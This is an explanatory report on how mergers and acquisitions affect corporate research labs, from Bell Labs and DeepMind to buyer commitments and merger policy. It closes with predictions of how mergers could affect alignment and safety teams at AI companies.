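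Governments changed that arrangement long before any merger did. In 1956, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. The settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The paper's 2017 version put the increase at 17% and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

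The lack of any increase in telecommunications probably reflects AT&T's control of that market. Newcomers could now use Bell's patents for free, but AT&T's telephone companies still bought most of their equipment from AT&T's own factories. Newcomers had little reason to invent a better telephone exchange if the main customer wouldn't buy it.

The second settlement went further by requiring AT&T to give up its local telephone companies in 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs, but several thousand of the lab's employees went to a new research company that the local telephone companies owned together. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American inventors produced 19% more telecommunications patents after the breakup, and that the inventions became more diverse. Bell's successor companies produced fewer patents than before, but just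 as many top inventions.

Almost all of the growth came from companies with no connection to Bell, so a study of Bell's successors alone would have found only a decline. To illustrate with invented shares, suppose Bell produced 30 of the first 100 telecommunications patents, and its count fell to 24 after the break-up. For the total to rise to 119, the other companies would have had to go from 70 patents to 95, an increase of more than a third.

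The result also has limits. Telephone networks were becoming digital at the time, which would have brought in new inventors under any ownership. Patents are also a poor measure of the physics and mathematics for which Bell Labs was famous.

The 1984 settlement separated AT&T's equipment business from its main customers, not from a competitor, so it wasn't simply a merger between competitors in reverse. Watzinger and Schnitzer note in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) that there is little evidence about breaking up dominant companies. They recommend it only where the benefits are substantial and regulators can't achieve them more cheaply. But their findings show that changing one company's boundaries can alter research at many others.

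Bell Labs changed owners twice more before it stopped doing basic physics research. In 1996, AT&T put most of the laboratory into a new equipment company, Lucent. When the internet boom ended, telephone companies cut their equipment purchases, and Lucent lost most of its workforce over the next few years. The laboratory was already far smaller when Lucent merged with its French competitor Alcatel in 2006.

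In 2008, Alcatel-Lucent ended Bell Labs' research in basic physics and semiconductors to concentrate on areas closer to its products, such as networks and software. Although this kind of cut to long-term research might be expected after a merger, the company was also losing large amounts of money, and an independent Lucent would have faced the same falling market. Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016 and still runs Bell Labs, so a list of closed labs would not include it.

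### Why famous closures can mislead

In 1920, nearly 300 large American companies funded research laboratories, according to Singer and Malkhi. By the 1940s, there were almost 3,000. The five cases here are a tiny, unusual fraction of the laboratories that have existed since, and they are well known partly because something dramatic happened to them.

Starting from closures causes a basic statistical problem. Suppose that 60 of 100 laboratories belong to companies that merge at some point over 20 years, and that mergers have no effect on whether a laboratory closes:

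| | Laboratories | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner merged | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Owner did not merge | 40 | 12 | 30% |

A historian who studied only the 30 closures might wrongly conclude that mergers were the main cause, because 18 of them (60%) followed a merger. To see the mistake, the historian would also have to look at the 70 laboratories that stayed open.

Large technology companies also make so many acquisitions that nearly every lab closure comes soon after one. If Microsoft had closed its Silicon Valley lab in a different year, people could have connected the closure with a different acquisition.

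A laboratory usually becomes famous after an exceptional run of discoveries, and such a run rarely continues for long under any owner. Bell Labs was never likely to invent something as important as the transistor every decade. A merger that happens to follow the best years will therefore seem to have caused a decline that was already likely. Seru described the same problem with companies that sell themselves soon after their one big idea.

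Struggling companies are also more likely to close laboratories and to be sold. RCA, Digital and Lucent were all struggling before their mergers. Singer and Malkhi themselves think a laboratory's fate depends mostly on how successful its parent company is, what the company needs and how much it values technical excellence. Xerox owned PARC for more than 50 years and was never taken over in that time, but it still gave the laboratory away in 2023, to the institute that had received RCA's laboratory.

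The biases in accounts of corporate labs mostly exaggerate the harm from mergers, but some hide it. Researchers who lost their jobs when a laboratory closed have more reason to write about it than researchers who went through an uneventful merger. DeepMind, an AI laboratory, grew after Google bought it in the same year that Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley lab. But harm can also go unnoticed when a small company's research group disappears into the buyer's departments without anyone writing its history, or when a buyer keeps a famous laboratory open but moves its staff to short-term work.

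A fairer test would start with a list made before anyone knew which laboratories would close, such as the survey of industrial laboratories that the US National Research Council published around 1920. Researchers could follow every laboratory on such a list, record each merger and change in research, and compare laboratories whose owners were in similar financial health. They would also need to follow the scientists, since the Microsoft and RCA cases show that people often continue in research after the company that hired them stops paying for it.

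## Which acquired research teams survive?

Acquired teams hold together better when their founders stay and the buyer runs them as a separate unit. On average, though, acquired employees leave much faster than the buyer's other new hires, and the gap is widest among senior and highly educated staff. A team can also survive with a far larger budget but lose some of its freedom to choose what to study, as probably happened at DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014. Buyers sometimes promise to protect research, but outsiders can hold them to it only if the promise is specific enough to check.

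### How many people leave

Kim's *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) used American census records to follow 230,000 employees of about 3,700 high-tech start-ups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. It compared them with regular hires of similar age, sex and pay who joined the same buyers in the same year. In the first year after the deal, 34% of the acquired employees left, versus 12% of the regular hires. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why*, gives the figure for acquired employees as 33%, from an earlier draft of Kim's paper.

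At these rates, a team of 100 would lose 34 people instead of 12. The full loss is probably larger, because Kim left out the roughly 10% of employees who never really joined the buyer. If 10 of the 100 never joined and 34% of the other 90 left, about 59 would remain after a year.

These figures don't show how many people left because of the sale. Kim compared acquired employees with the buyer's new recruits, not with staff at start-ups that stayed independent. Independent start-ups lose people too, and some run out of money and lose everyone. The gap also narrowed over the next two years as more of the ordinary recruits left. Kim's estimates of the gap range from 22 percentage points down to 8.

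The census records don't show people's occupations or whether they resigned or were dismissed. Kim doubts that mass dismissals explain the result, because leavers from both groups were about equally likely to become unemployed. Start-ups with patents also lost no more people than those without, although a buyer that wanted only the technology would have had the most reason to dismiss staff at start-ups with patents.

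Researchers may be especially likely to leave. Ng and Stuart (2022) made a similar comparison in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, using more than 30 million résumés, and found a larger gap for people in senior jobs and those with advanced degrees.

*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) gives separate figures for eight large technology companies, based mainly on LinkedIn profiles. The last column below compares acquired staff with people who had worked at the buyer for about as long as the acquired staff had at the start-up.

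| Buyer | Acquired staff still there after 3 years | After 5 years | Gap with the buyer's own staff after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 53% | 47% | 25 points |
| Cisco | 49% | 35% | 19 points |
| Facebook | 44% | 32% | 53 points |
| Microsoft | 43% | 32% | 26 points |
| Google | 42% | 33% | 45 points |

Google and Microsoft kept almost the same share of acquired staff, but the gap in retention between acquired staff and the company's own employees was much larger at Google because fewer of its own employees left.

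The best evidence on researchers comes from Ornaghi and Cassi's study of drug company inventors. An acquisition raised the share of inventors who stopped patenting by 8 to 18 percentage points, and the share who moved to another employer by 12 to 19 points. The most productive inventors were also more likely to leave, as ProMarket's *Do pharmaceutical acquisitions undermine innovation by disrupting human capital* (2026) stresses. This suggests that buyers did not simply keep the best scientists and dismiss the rest. But Ornaghi and Cassi cite a study by Katrin Hussinger in which key inventors were more likely to stay.

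### Why people leave, and why those who stay produce less

Ordinary recruits choose their new employer, but most employees of an acquired start-up have no say in who buys it. Kim thinks this explains much of the difference. To test the idea, Kim measured how "entrepreneurial" each company was by the share of its former staff who had moved to young companies. Acquired employees were more likely to leave if their start-up scored higher than the buyer. Ordinary recruits who had moved from a higher-scoring company to a lower-scoring one were not more likely to leave.

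One former start-up employee told Kim that the buyer's rules and internal language took months to learn, and that the buyer's priority was to minimize mistakes. That priority would be a particular problem for long-horizon research, where most attempts fail.

Pay affects when people leave. Buyers often give acquired staff shares that become theirs only if they stay, usually in stages over three or four years. In Kim's study, the best-paid quarter of acquired employees began leaving at an unusually high rate only in the second year. Kim suggests they were waiting for their shares, but had no access to the contracts to check this. If so, someone looking at a laboratory a year after its sale might wrongly conclude that the buyer had kept the best people.

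Those who stay may also have less reason to work hard on a new idea. One invention can make a start-up engineer's shares valuable, but it would barely move a large company's share price. Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, found that acquired inventors became less productive than inventors at companies that had not been acquired, and that their output converged with that of the buyer's own inventors. Kapoor and Lim attribute the lower productivity to weaker incentives. Acquired inventors did better if the two companies had similar working routines and moderately similar skills, and if their old company was large relative to the buyer.

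Among 3,933 inventors at acquired drug companies, output fell most for those who lost the most status in the combined company. A scientist who ran a small company's main project may become one of many group leaders competing for equipment and assistants.

The evidence is mixed on whether a buyer should leave an acquired team alone. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) found a smaller gap in departures when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit, when its founders stayed, and among employees who had worked there longer. But Ornaghi and Cassi found that, among inventors who stayed, the decline in output was almost entirely among those who didn't work with the buyer's scientists.

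Both results could be true. People may be more willing to stay if their unit is kept separate, and still gain from joint projects with the buyer. Or the buyer's scientists may choose to work with the acquired inventors who were already doing best, in which case the collaboration itself may not have helped.

Buyers also treat some teams differently from the start. *Acqui-hires*, a study of start-ups bought for their people, found that buyers kept teams with disruptive knowledge together and dispersed the others. Founders were more likely to leave early when the buyer's approach did not suit the team's kind of knowledge.

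Experience with acquisitions seems to help companies keep the staff they acquire. In Kim's 2020 study, when the two companies were badly matched, each start-up the buyer had previously bought was associated with a departure rate 0.9 percentage points lower. The average departure rate was about 60%, so the difference is substantial for companies that have bought dozens of start-ups.

### Do the leavers continue their research?

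When employees leave an acquired start-up, some of its knowledge goes with them. Ederer and colleagues found that the patents of acquired start-ups received more citations after the deal than similar patents, including from companies other than the buyer. The increase was larger when fewer of the start-up's employees stayed, which suggests that those who left spread what they knew. But patent citations refer to finished work, so they don't show whether anyone continued the projects that were still under way.

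The drug company Eli Lilly lost many of the senior people at Hybritech, a biotechnology company in San Diego, after buying it in 1986. Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition* reports that former employees started other companies in the area, including Amylin and Nanogen. Kim (2024), in *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, finds that many people who leave acquired start-ups form new companies, some of which compete with the buyer.

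Amylin did not continue Hybritech's research, though. Hybritech had worked on antibodies, mainly for medical tests, while Amylin studied hormones that control blood sugar. Years later, Lilly paid to share in Amylin's diabetes drug exenatide. Hybritech's sale did not end these people's research careers and may even have led to research that would not otherwise have happened, but the original programme stayed with Lilly.

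A project that depends on ten years of data or on the company's patents is especially hard to continue elsewhere, because the buyer owns both. Some acquired employees have also signed agreements not to work for a competitor. Even in drug research, where many laboratories need similar skills, Ornaghi and Cassi found that inventors who moved patented less than the inventors they were matched with.

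### DeepMind's growth under Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build general-purpose AI, which most researchers then considered very distant, and had no product on sale. In January 2014, Google bought the company for a reported $400 million to $650 million.

For the next nine years, DeepMind had several of the advantages that Kim associates with keeping people. Hassabis continued to lead it, and it remained a separate laboratory in London, thousands of miles from Google's headquarters. It grew from fewer than 100 employees to about 1,000. It lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year in the late 2010s, and in 2019 its parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

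The money paid for long-horizon research with no obvious customer. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2020, its AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which biologists had worked on for half a century. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

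DeepMind might have done all this without Google, since OpenAI, an independent rival, raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. But outside investors usually want to know when they will get their money back, and Google could afford to wait. *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hassabis said in January 2026 that DeepMind felt no "immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions about advertising. OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion that year, was already testing adverts.

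### DeepMind's freedom to choose its research

DeepMind's managers spent years trying to secure more independence from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reported that they proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, published in The Wall Street Journal the following month. After that, DeepMind's freedom depended on Google continuing to see it as worthwhile.

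That became less certain after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which Google saw as a threat to its search business. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and assigned the combined group, Google DeepMind, to build its Gemini models.

The new group also became more cautious about publishing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported stricter vetting of research papers, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to excerpts of the report in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company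 now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google published that work in 2017, and its competitors then built on it. This case fits well with Arora and colleagues' finding that companies publish less when rivals use their research.

The changes in 2026 may have gone further than a six-month delay, which doesn't stop anyone from doing the research. In July, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed a Financial Times report that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team as part of an overhaul of its research strategy. A week later, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has worked at DeepMind for 13 years. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, write that Kavukcuoglu reports directly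 to Pichai and is responsible for Gemini, the Gemini app and long-term AI research. He therefore has to meet product deadlines while protecting research that doesn't help to meet them.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed that power was moving to its California headquarters and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Neither account is conclusive, because the engineers spoke anonymously during a difficult period and Google had an interest in reassuring its staff.

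Some well-known researchers have left. Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans went to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other prominent engineers to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific research. Dean said that working outside a public company would let the team make choices that aren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Alphabet is investing in Discovery Loop, so it may still benefit from the team's research. But not everyone left for more freedom. The employees who spoke to Nolan also mentioned burnout and the chance to get rich by joining a company before it went public.

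DeepMind's total budget is weak evidence of how much long-horizon research it still does. Suppose a laboratory spends half of its $100 million budget on long-horizon work. If the budget grows to $400 million and the long-horizon share falls to a quarter, the laboratory spends twice as much on that work as before, even though its researchers may feel that it has become a product group. Google doesn't publish the figures that would show whether this has happened at DeepMind.

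The purchase also doesn't fully explain the tighter control, which came nine years later and soon after a rival's success. OpenAI became more secretive in the same period without being bought. Google probably wanted more control because of competition, and ownership allowed it to take that control.

### What buyers have promised

DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of its members, so outsiders could not tell whether it did anything. In 2021, Singh reported that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Some other buyers have made public commitments, or had to accept conditions from a regulator:

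| Deal | Commitment | Who could enforce it | When it ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's bid for AstraZeneca, 2014 | Keep at least 20% of the merged company's research staff in Britain | Unclear | After five years, or sooner if circumstances changed | The bid failed |
| Novartis's purchase of GSK's cancer drugs, 2015 | Transfer two drug projects to another company | European Commission | Mostly on transfer | Both drugs reached the market |
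| SoftBank's purchase of Arm, 2016 | Double Arm's British staff | Britain's Takeover Panel | September 2021 | Arm roughly doubled its staff, then announced cuts |
| Dow's merger with DuPont, 2017 | Sell much of DuPont's pesticide business, with most of its research organization | European Commission | On completion of the sale | The buyer continued the research |

**Pfizer and AstraZeneca.** British politicians were suspicious of Pfizer's bid for AstraZeneca because Pfizer had announced three years earlier that it would leave its laboratory in Sandwich. Pfizer's chief executive, Ian Read, therefore wrote to the prime minister promising, among other things, to finish AstraZeneca's new research centre in Cambridge.

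The 20% promise would not have prevented large cuts. If the merged company had 10,000 researchers, it would have had to keep 2,000 in Britain, but if it then cut the total to 6,000, it would have had to keep only 1,200. Pfizer also reserved the right to change its commitments if circumstances changed significantly, without saying who would decide whether they had.

AstraZeneca rejected Pfizer's final offer in May 2014, so Pfizer never had to keep its promises. AstraZeneca's research spending then grew from about $5.6 billion in 2014 to $13.6 billion in 2024, partly because it bought the drug company Alexion. It opened the Cambridge centre in 2021, several years late. Nobody knows what Pfizer would have done if the merger had gone through.

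**SoftBank and Arm.** After the Pfizer affair, the Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, changed its rules. From January 2015, a bidder could give a formal undertaking with precise terms and a deadline, which the Panel could enforce in court. The Japanese company SoftBank gave such an undertaking when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. It promised to double Arm's British staff within five years, keep at least 70% of them in technical jobs and keep the headquarters in Cambridge.

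Arm's British workforce grew from roughly 1,700 to about 3,500. In March 2022, six months after the undertakings expired, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its jobs worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States. The expiry may have prompted the cuts, but SoftBank's plan to sell Arm to the chipmaker Nvidia had also collapsed a month earlier, and Arm was preparing to sell shares to the public instead.

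The undertaking probably made SoftBank hire more people in Britain than it otherwise would have, but the undertaking didn't specify what they should work on. An engineer finishing next year's chip counted the same as one exploring a design that might take 15 years.

**Novartis and GSK.** Here the Commission's conditions instead changed who owned the research. GSK sold a pair of drugs for melanoma, and Novartis was testing a competing pair, encorafenib and binimetinib. Buying GSK's drugs would have given Novartis a reason to drop its own, as in a killer acquisition. The Commission made Novartis transfer its pair to Array BioPharma, the small American company that had discovered binimetinib. The FDA approved the combination in June 2018, and Pfizer bought Array the following year for about $11 billion.

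Regulators could easily check this condition because it concerned two named drugs already in late-stage trials. They also didn't need to supervise Array for years, since Array had no competing drug to protect and wanted the projects to succeed. Such a condition would be much harder to write for research that has not yet produced anything to name.

**Dow and DuPont.** Here the Commission tried to protect early research as well. It had to approve the buyer, the chemical company FMC, which completed the purchase in November 2017. One of the projects FMC took over was tetflupyrolimet, a rice herbicide that kills weeds in a new way. Peru gave the herbicide its first approval in 2025, more than ten years after DuPont's chemists discovered it.

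This is encouraging, but FMC never had to spend a fixed amount on research and could have closed the laboratories later. The remedy was also possible only because the pesticide research belonged to a business that another company wanted to buy. It did not help DuPont's central laboratory, which served the whole company and had already been cut.

### What merger policy covers

European and American regulators can object to a merger because it would harm innovation. In its 2004 guidelines, the European Commission already recognized the danger of combining two important innovators, such as companies with competing drugs in development, and it pays more attention to killer acquisitions in its 2026 draft revision. Ederer and colleagues note that the largest digital platforms must also tell the Commission about every planned purchase of a digital company, even one too small for an ordinary merger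 review.

US competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines allow them to judge a series of small acquisitions together. The guidelines also cover competition between employers for workers, which could matter for specialized researchers with few possible employers. The authorities kept the guidelines after the change of government in 2025.

Regulators now mainly ask whether a merger would reduce competition, so a buyer with no competing research can usually close a laboratory or drop a project without giving them a reason to object. For example, a stricter policy on killer acquisitions would not have stopped Merck from shelving pembrolizumab. Ornaghi and Cassi want regulators to also consider whether a merger will drive scientists out of research. That would be difficult to predict for a single deal, and ProMarket's article accepts that some acquisitions help innovation.

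## What does the evidence predict for AI alignment research?

If two AI companies merge, some of their alignment researchers will probably leave. Research with distant benefits will be at risk if the merged company is short of money. Teams that the products depend on are at less risk, although the merged company will probably combine teams that do the same job. Most of the evidence for these predictions comes from other industries, because few AI companies with safety teams have merged. A merger might also help alignment research, for example by giving a company less reason to rush out its next model.

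### Is alignment research long-horizon and unprofitable?

Some alignment research is commercially useful. Companies train chatbots on human feedback, where people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model better behaved but also more useful, so a company would do it for commercial reasons alone. Monitoring systems flag dangerous actions by a model, and misuse filters block requests for help with harmful activities such as cyberattacks. Both can prevent incidents that would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

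A company may even have to delay selling a product until its filters are good enough. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its misuse filters improved. During such a pause, each week the filter team saves gives the company another week of sales.

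Other alignment work is harder to sell:

| Work | When it is likely to pay off | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | With the next model | Mainly the company |
| Monitoring and misuse filters | Immediately | The company, and people an incident would have harmed |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network | Uncertain, though some tools are already useful | The company, and others if it publishes |
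| Published safety tests | Within months | Customers, regulators and rivals |
| Theory of how training shapes a model's aims | Perhaps after many years | Everyone who builds or uses AI |

One team may do several of these jobs, which would make it easy for a new owner to shift people towards product work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a single team that develops Claude's character and studies how to oversee models and manage unexpected behaviour.

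Experts disagree about how distant the theoretical benefits are. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower AI development. Lifland doubts that companies are only a year or two from knowing how to align systems much smarter than people, even with AI helping to do the research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small. If AI systems greatly speed up this research, a result that now looks 15 years away could arrive much sooner, and the evidence on long-horizon research would apply to less of the field.

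A short deadline can also weaken the case for slow projects. In May 2026, with no merger involved, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects, which seem to concern security, by four and a half months. It moved the resources to a broader set of improvements that it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated computer networks would be practical within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. A manager who cared only about safety could make the same choice, because a defence is of little use if it arrives after the danger.

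### How much do companies spend on it?

Safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of running Claude for customers. If half of that total went to research and development, and safety received 6% of that half throughout the quarter, safety work would have used about $300 million worth of computing in three months. But theorists need little computing power, so we can learn almost nothing about them from this measure.

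Staff numbers show a similar pattern. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) found that spending on safety jobs looked tiny compared with spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the count at roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their staff. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. The summary objects that the count has no definition of safety work, so it may combine people who do very different jobs.

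The number of people working on AI safety can change quickly. Rojas reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the previous months. Olson counted about 170 full-time safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined in March. The two figures don't cover exactly the same kinds of work, but the comparison suggests that a few decisions by senior managers can matter more than years of gradual growth, and a merger can change who makes those decisions.

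### Two monitoring teams

Suppose one AI company buys another of the same size, and each has a monitoring team and a theory team. At first the merged company sells both companies' models, so it needs both monitoring systems. Once it has moved all its customers to one model, the two monitoring teams are doing the same job.

Suppose that without monitoring, incidents would cost the merged company an average of 100 a year. Each team's system costs 10 a year and catches 80% of incidents.

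| Monitoring systems in use | Yearly cost of incidents | Saved by the last system added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | |
| One | 20 | 80 |
| Two, with unrelated blind spots | 4 | 16 |
| Two, with nearly the same blind spots | 18 | 2 |

The company will keep one system. Keeping the other costs 10. If the two miss different things, the second system saves 16, so the company should keep it too. If they miss nearly the same things, it saves only 2, and the company should drop it.

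Managers can find out whether one system duplicates the other by testing both on the same incidents, but this takes time. After Pfizer bought Wyeth, it took less than a month to choose which laboratories to keep. An AI company that decided as quickly could easily mistake a useful second system for a duplicate.

The evidence that merged companies combine similar research is reasonably good. Cassiman and colleagues found this in the 31 mergers they studied, and Hewlett-Packard did it with the research center it acquired through Compaq. Combining two teams doesn't have to mean dismissing anyone, and the combined team might build a better system than either could have. The prediction that a merged AI company would do the same would fail if the company kept selling both models, or if a regulator required two independent systems.

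### Two theory teams

The theory teams don't support any current product. Suppose each team costs 5 and has a 10% chance of finding a valuable result in 15 years. Discounted to today at 8% a year, that result would be worth 160 to the whole AI industry. The theorists publish their results, so every company gains in proportion to its market share. Each of the two companies has a quarter of the market.

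| Theory team | Worth to its owner at 8% | Worth to its owner at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Either team before the merger | 4 | 2.3 |
| One team after the merger | 8 | 4.6 |
| A second team with a different approach | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| A second team with nearly the same approach | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Before the merger, neither team is commercially worth its cost of 5. If the companies fund them anyway, their leaders probably care about the results for other reasons or use the teams to attract recruits. The merged company keeps half of the benefit instead of a quarter, so at 8% it has a commercial reason to fund one team, and to fund the second too if it takes a different approach. At 12%, neither team is worth its cost.

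The merger could therefore make theory a sensible investment rather than a charitable expense. The main evidence for this is that Arora and colleagues found companies publish less science when their rivals use it. But they studied science in general, and nobody has measured whether mergers revive this kind of research.

New leaders may also judge the work differently. A theory team that survives because the chief executive believes in it would have to persuade new managers after a merger, before it has results to show them. The Organon researchers who developed pembrolizumab were in much the same position. If the buyer's leaders care less about the subject than the target's did, they could close the team even though the merger has made it more valuable to the company.

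The merged company might also keep the team but publish less, as the more recently acquired companies did in Arora and colleagues' study. Safety research is much less valuable to the public if it stays secret, because other companies can't use it.

### Competition for recruits

Amodei argues that rivalry encourages companies to take safety seriously, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. Other companies can also adopt published methods.

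A merger would give companies less reason to offer researchers good conditions for safety work. If four companies compete for a researcher and two of them merge, the researcher still has three possible employers, so the effect would be small. It would be much larger if the only two companies with serious theory teams merged.

The evidence for this argument is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he has an interest in presenting Anthropic's strategy as a success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

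### Debt and computing contracts

If a heavily indebted AI company behaved like the companies in Mezzanotti and Simcoe's study of the 2008 crisis, it would cut theory and exploratory interpretability before it cut monitoring.

The largest AI companies may not need to borrow to merge, because they can pay with shares. Anthropic also had plenty of cash before it went public in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $131 billion and took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year.

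However, it had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Anthropic's cash would have covered about a sixth of that. These contracts could have a similar effect to debt if the payments are due whether or not customers keep buying. A merged company with contracts this large could come under heavy financial pressure if sales fell, even if it had no loans. It could try to renegotiate the contracts or sell computing power it didn't need, but it might also cut research.

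### Losing a few specialists

Alignment teams are often small, so a few departures can end a project. In Kim's study of start-ups, 34% of acquired employees left within a year, compared with 12% of ordinary recruits. If a project depends on three people who each decide independently whether to stay, the chance that all three are still there after a year is 68% at the lower departure rate and 29% at the higher one.

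Both percentages are rough because colleagues often leave together. Kim also studied start-ups of every kind, and a buyer that wanted the researchers might pay them unusually well to stay. But the other studies of acquired staff found especially large losses among senior people, people with advanced degrees, and productive inventors. Most alignment researchers belong to at least one of these groups.

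Whether researchers who leave can continue their work depends on what it requires. A theorist can continue at a university, a non-profit institute or another company, but an interpretability researcher who studies the internals of an unreleased model loses access to that model. A monitoring researcher also loses access to the records of past incidents. Departures would therefore do the most damage to work that depends on the company's own models and data, although theory is more exposed to budget cuts.

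### Would a company buy safety research to stop it?

Most alignment research does not compete with any product, so companies usually have little motive for a killer acquisition. If a start-up invents a better way to monitor models, a large AI company that buys the start-up will usually want to use the method, because it takes no sales away from the company's own models and may make them easier to sell.

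The motive is stronger when a finding threatens sales. Suppose a small testing company, worth 5 as an independent business, is about to publish a result that would cost a large AI company 40 in lost sales. If nobody else could discover the problem, the AI company would pay up to 40 to keep the result secret. But if three other testing companies each have a 50% chance of finding the same problem, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. Secrecy is then worth only 5 to the AI company, which is no more than the testing company is worth as an independent business.

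This makes independent testers important. A merger between two AI companies could also remove a tester, because AI companies sometimes examine each other's models. A safety team inside a company is easier to silence than an outside tester, because its managers can refuse permission to publish, which requires no acquisition. Outsiders might not notice, since the team might still appear on the company's website.

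No company is known to have bought a safety project in order to end it. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company with this motive would hide that motive. Estimates of killer acquisitions among drug makers don't help much either, since they apply to projects that could compete with the buyer's drugs.

### Safety teams lost without a merger

OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than new products.

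OpenAI had not merged with anyone. If it had done so that spring, many people would probably have blamed the deal.

Some of the research continued elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work, and Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic was itself founded by people who had left OpenAI earlier. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the seven founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

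Nolan also describes tension at Anthropic as it grew to more than 5,000 employees and sold shares to the public. Former employees said the company had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September 2026. Like a merger, growth can put safety researchers under new managers and bring in colleagues with other priorities.

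### SpaceX and xAI

The most relevant merger so far took place in February 2026, when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI, his AI company, which makes the Grok models. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety work, announced that month that he was leaving. At least six other researchers and another co-founder had left in the previous few weeks.

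*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes a former employee who told The Verge, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another source, who left early in 2026, said xAI had let its safety team go and barely reviewed its models for safety any more. The source thought this partly explained why Grok had turned towards sexual content.

These losses seem to have started before the merger. Grok's sexual images had already caused a scandal in January, and founders had been leaving for longer. *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) reports six departures, five of them in the previous 12 months.

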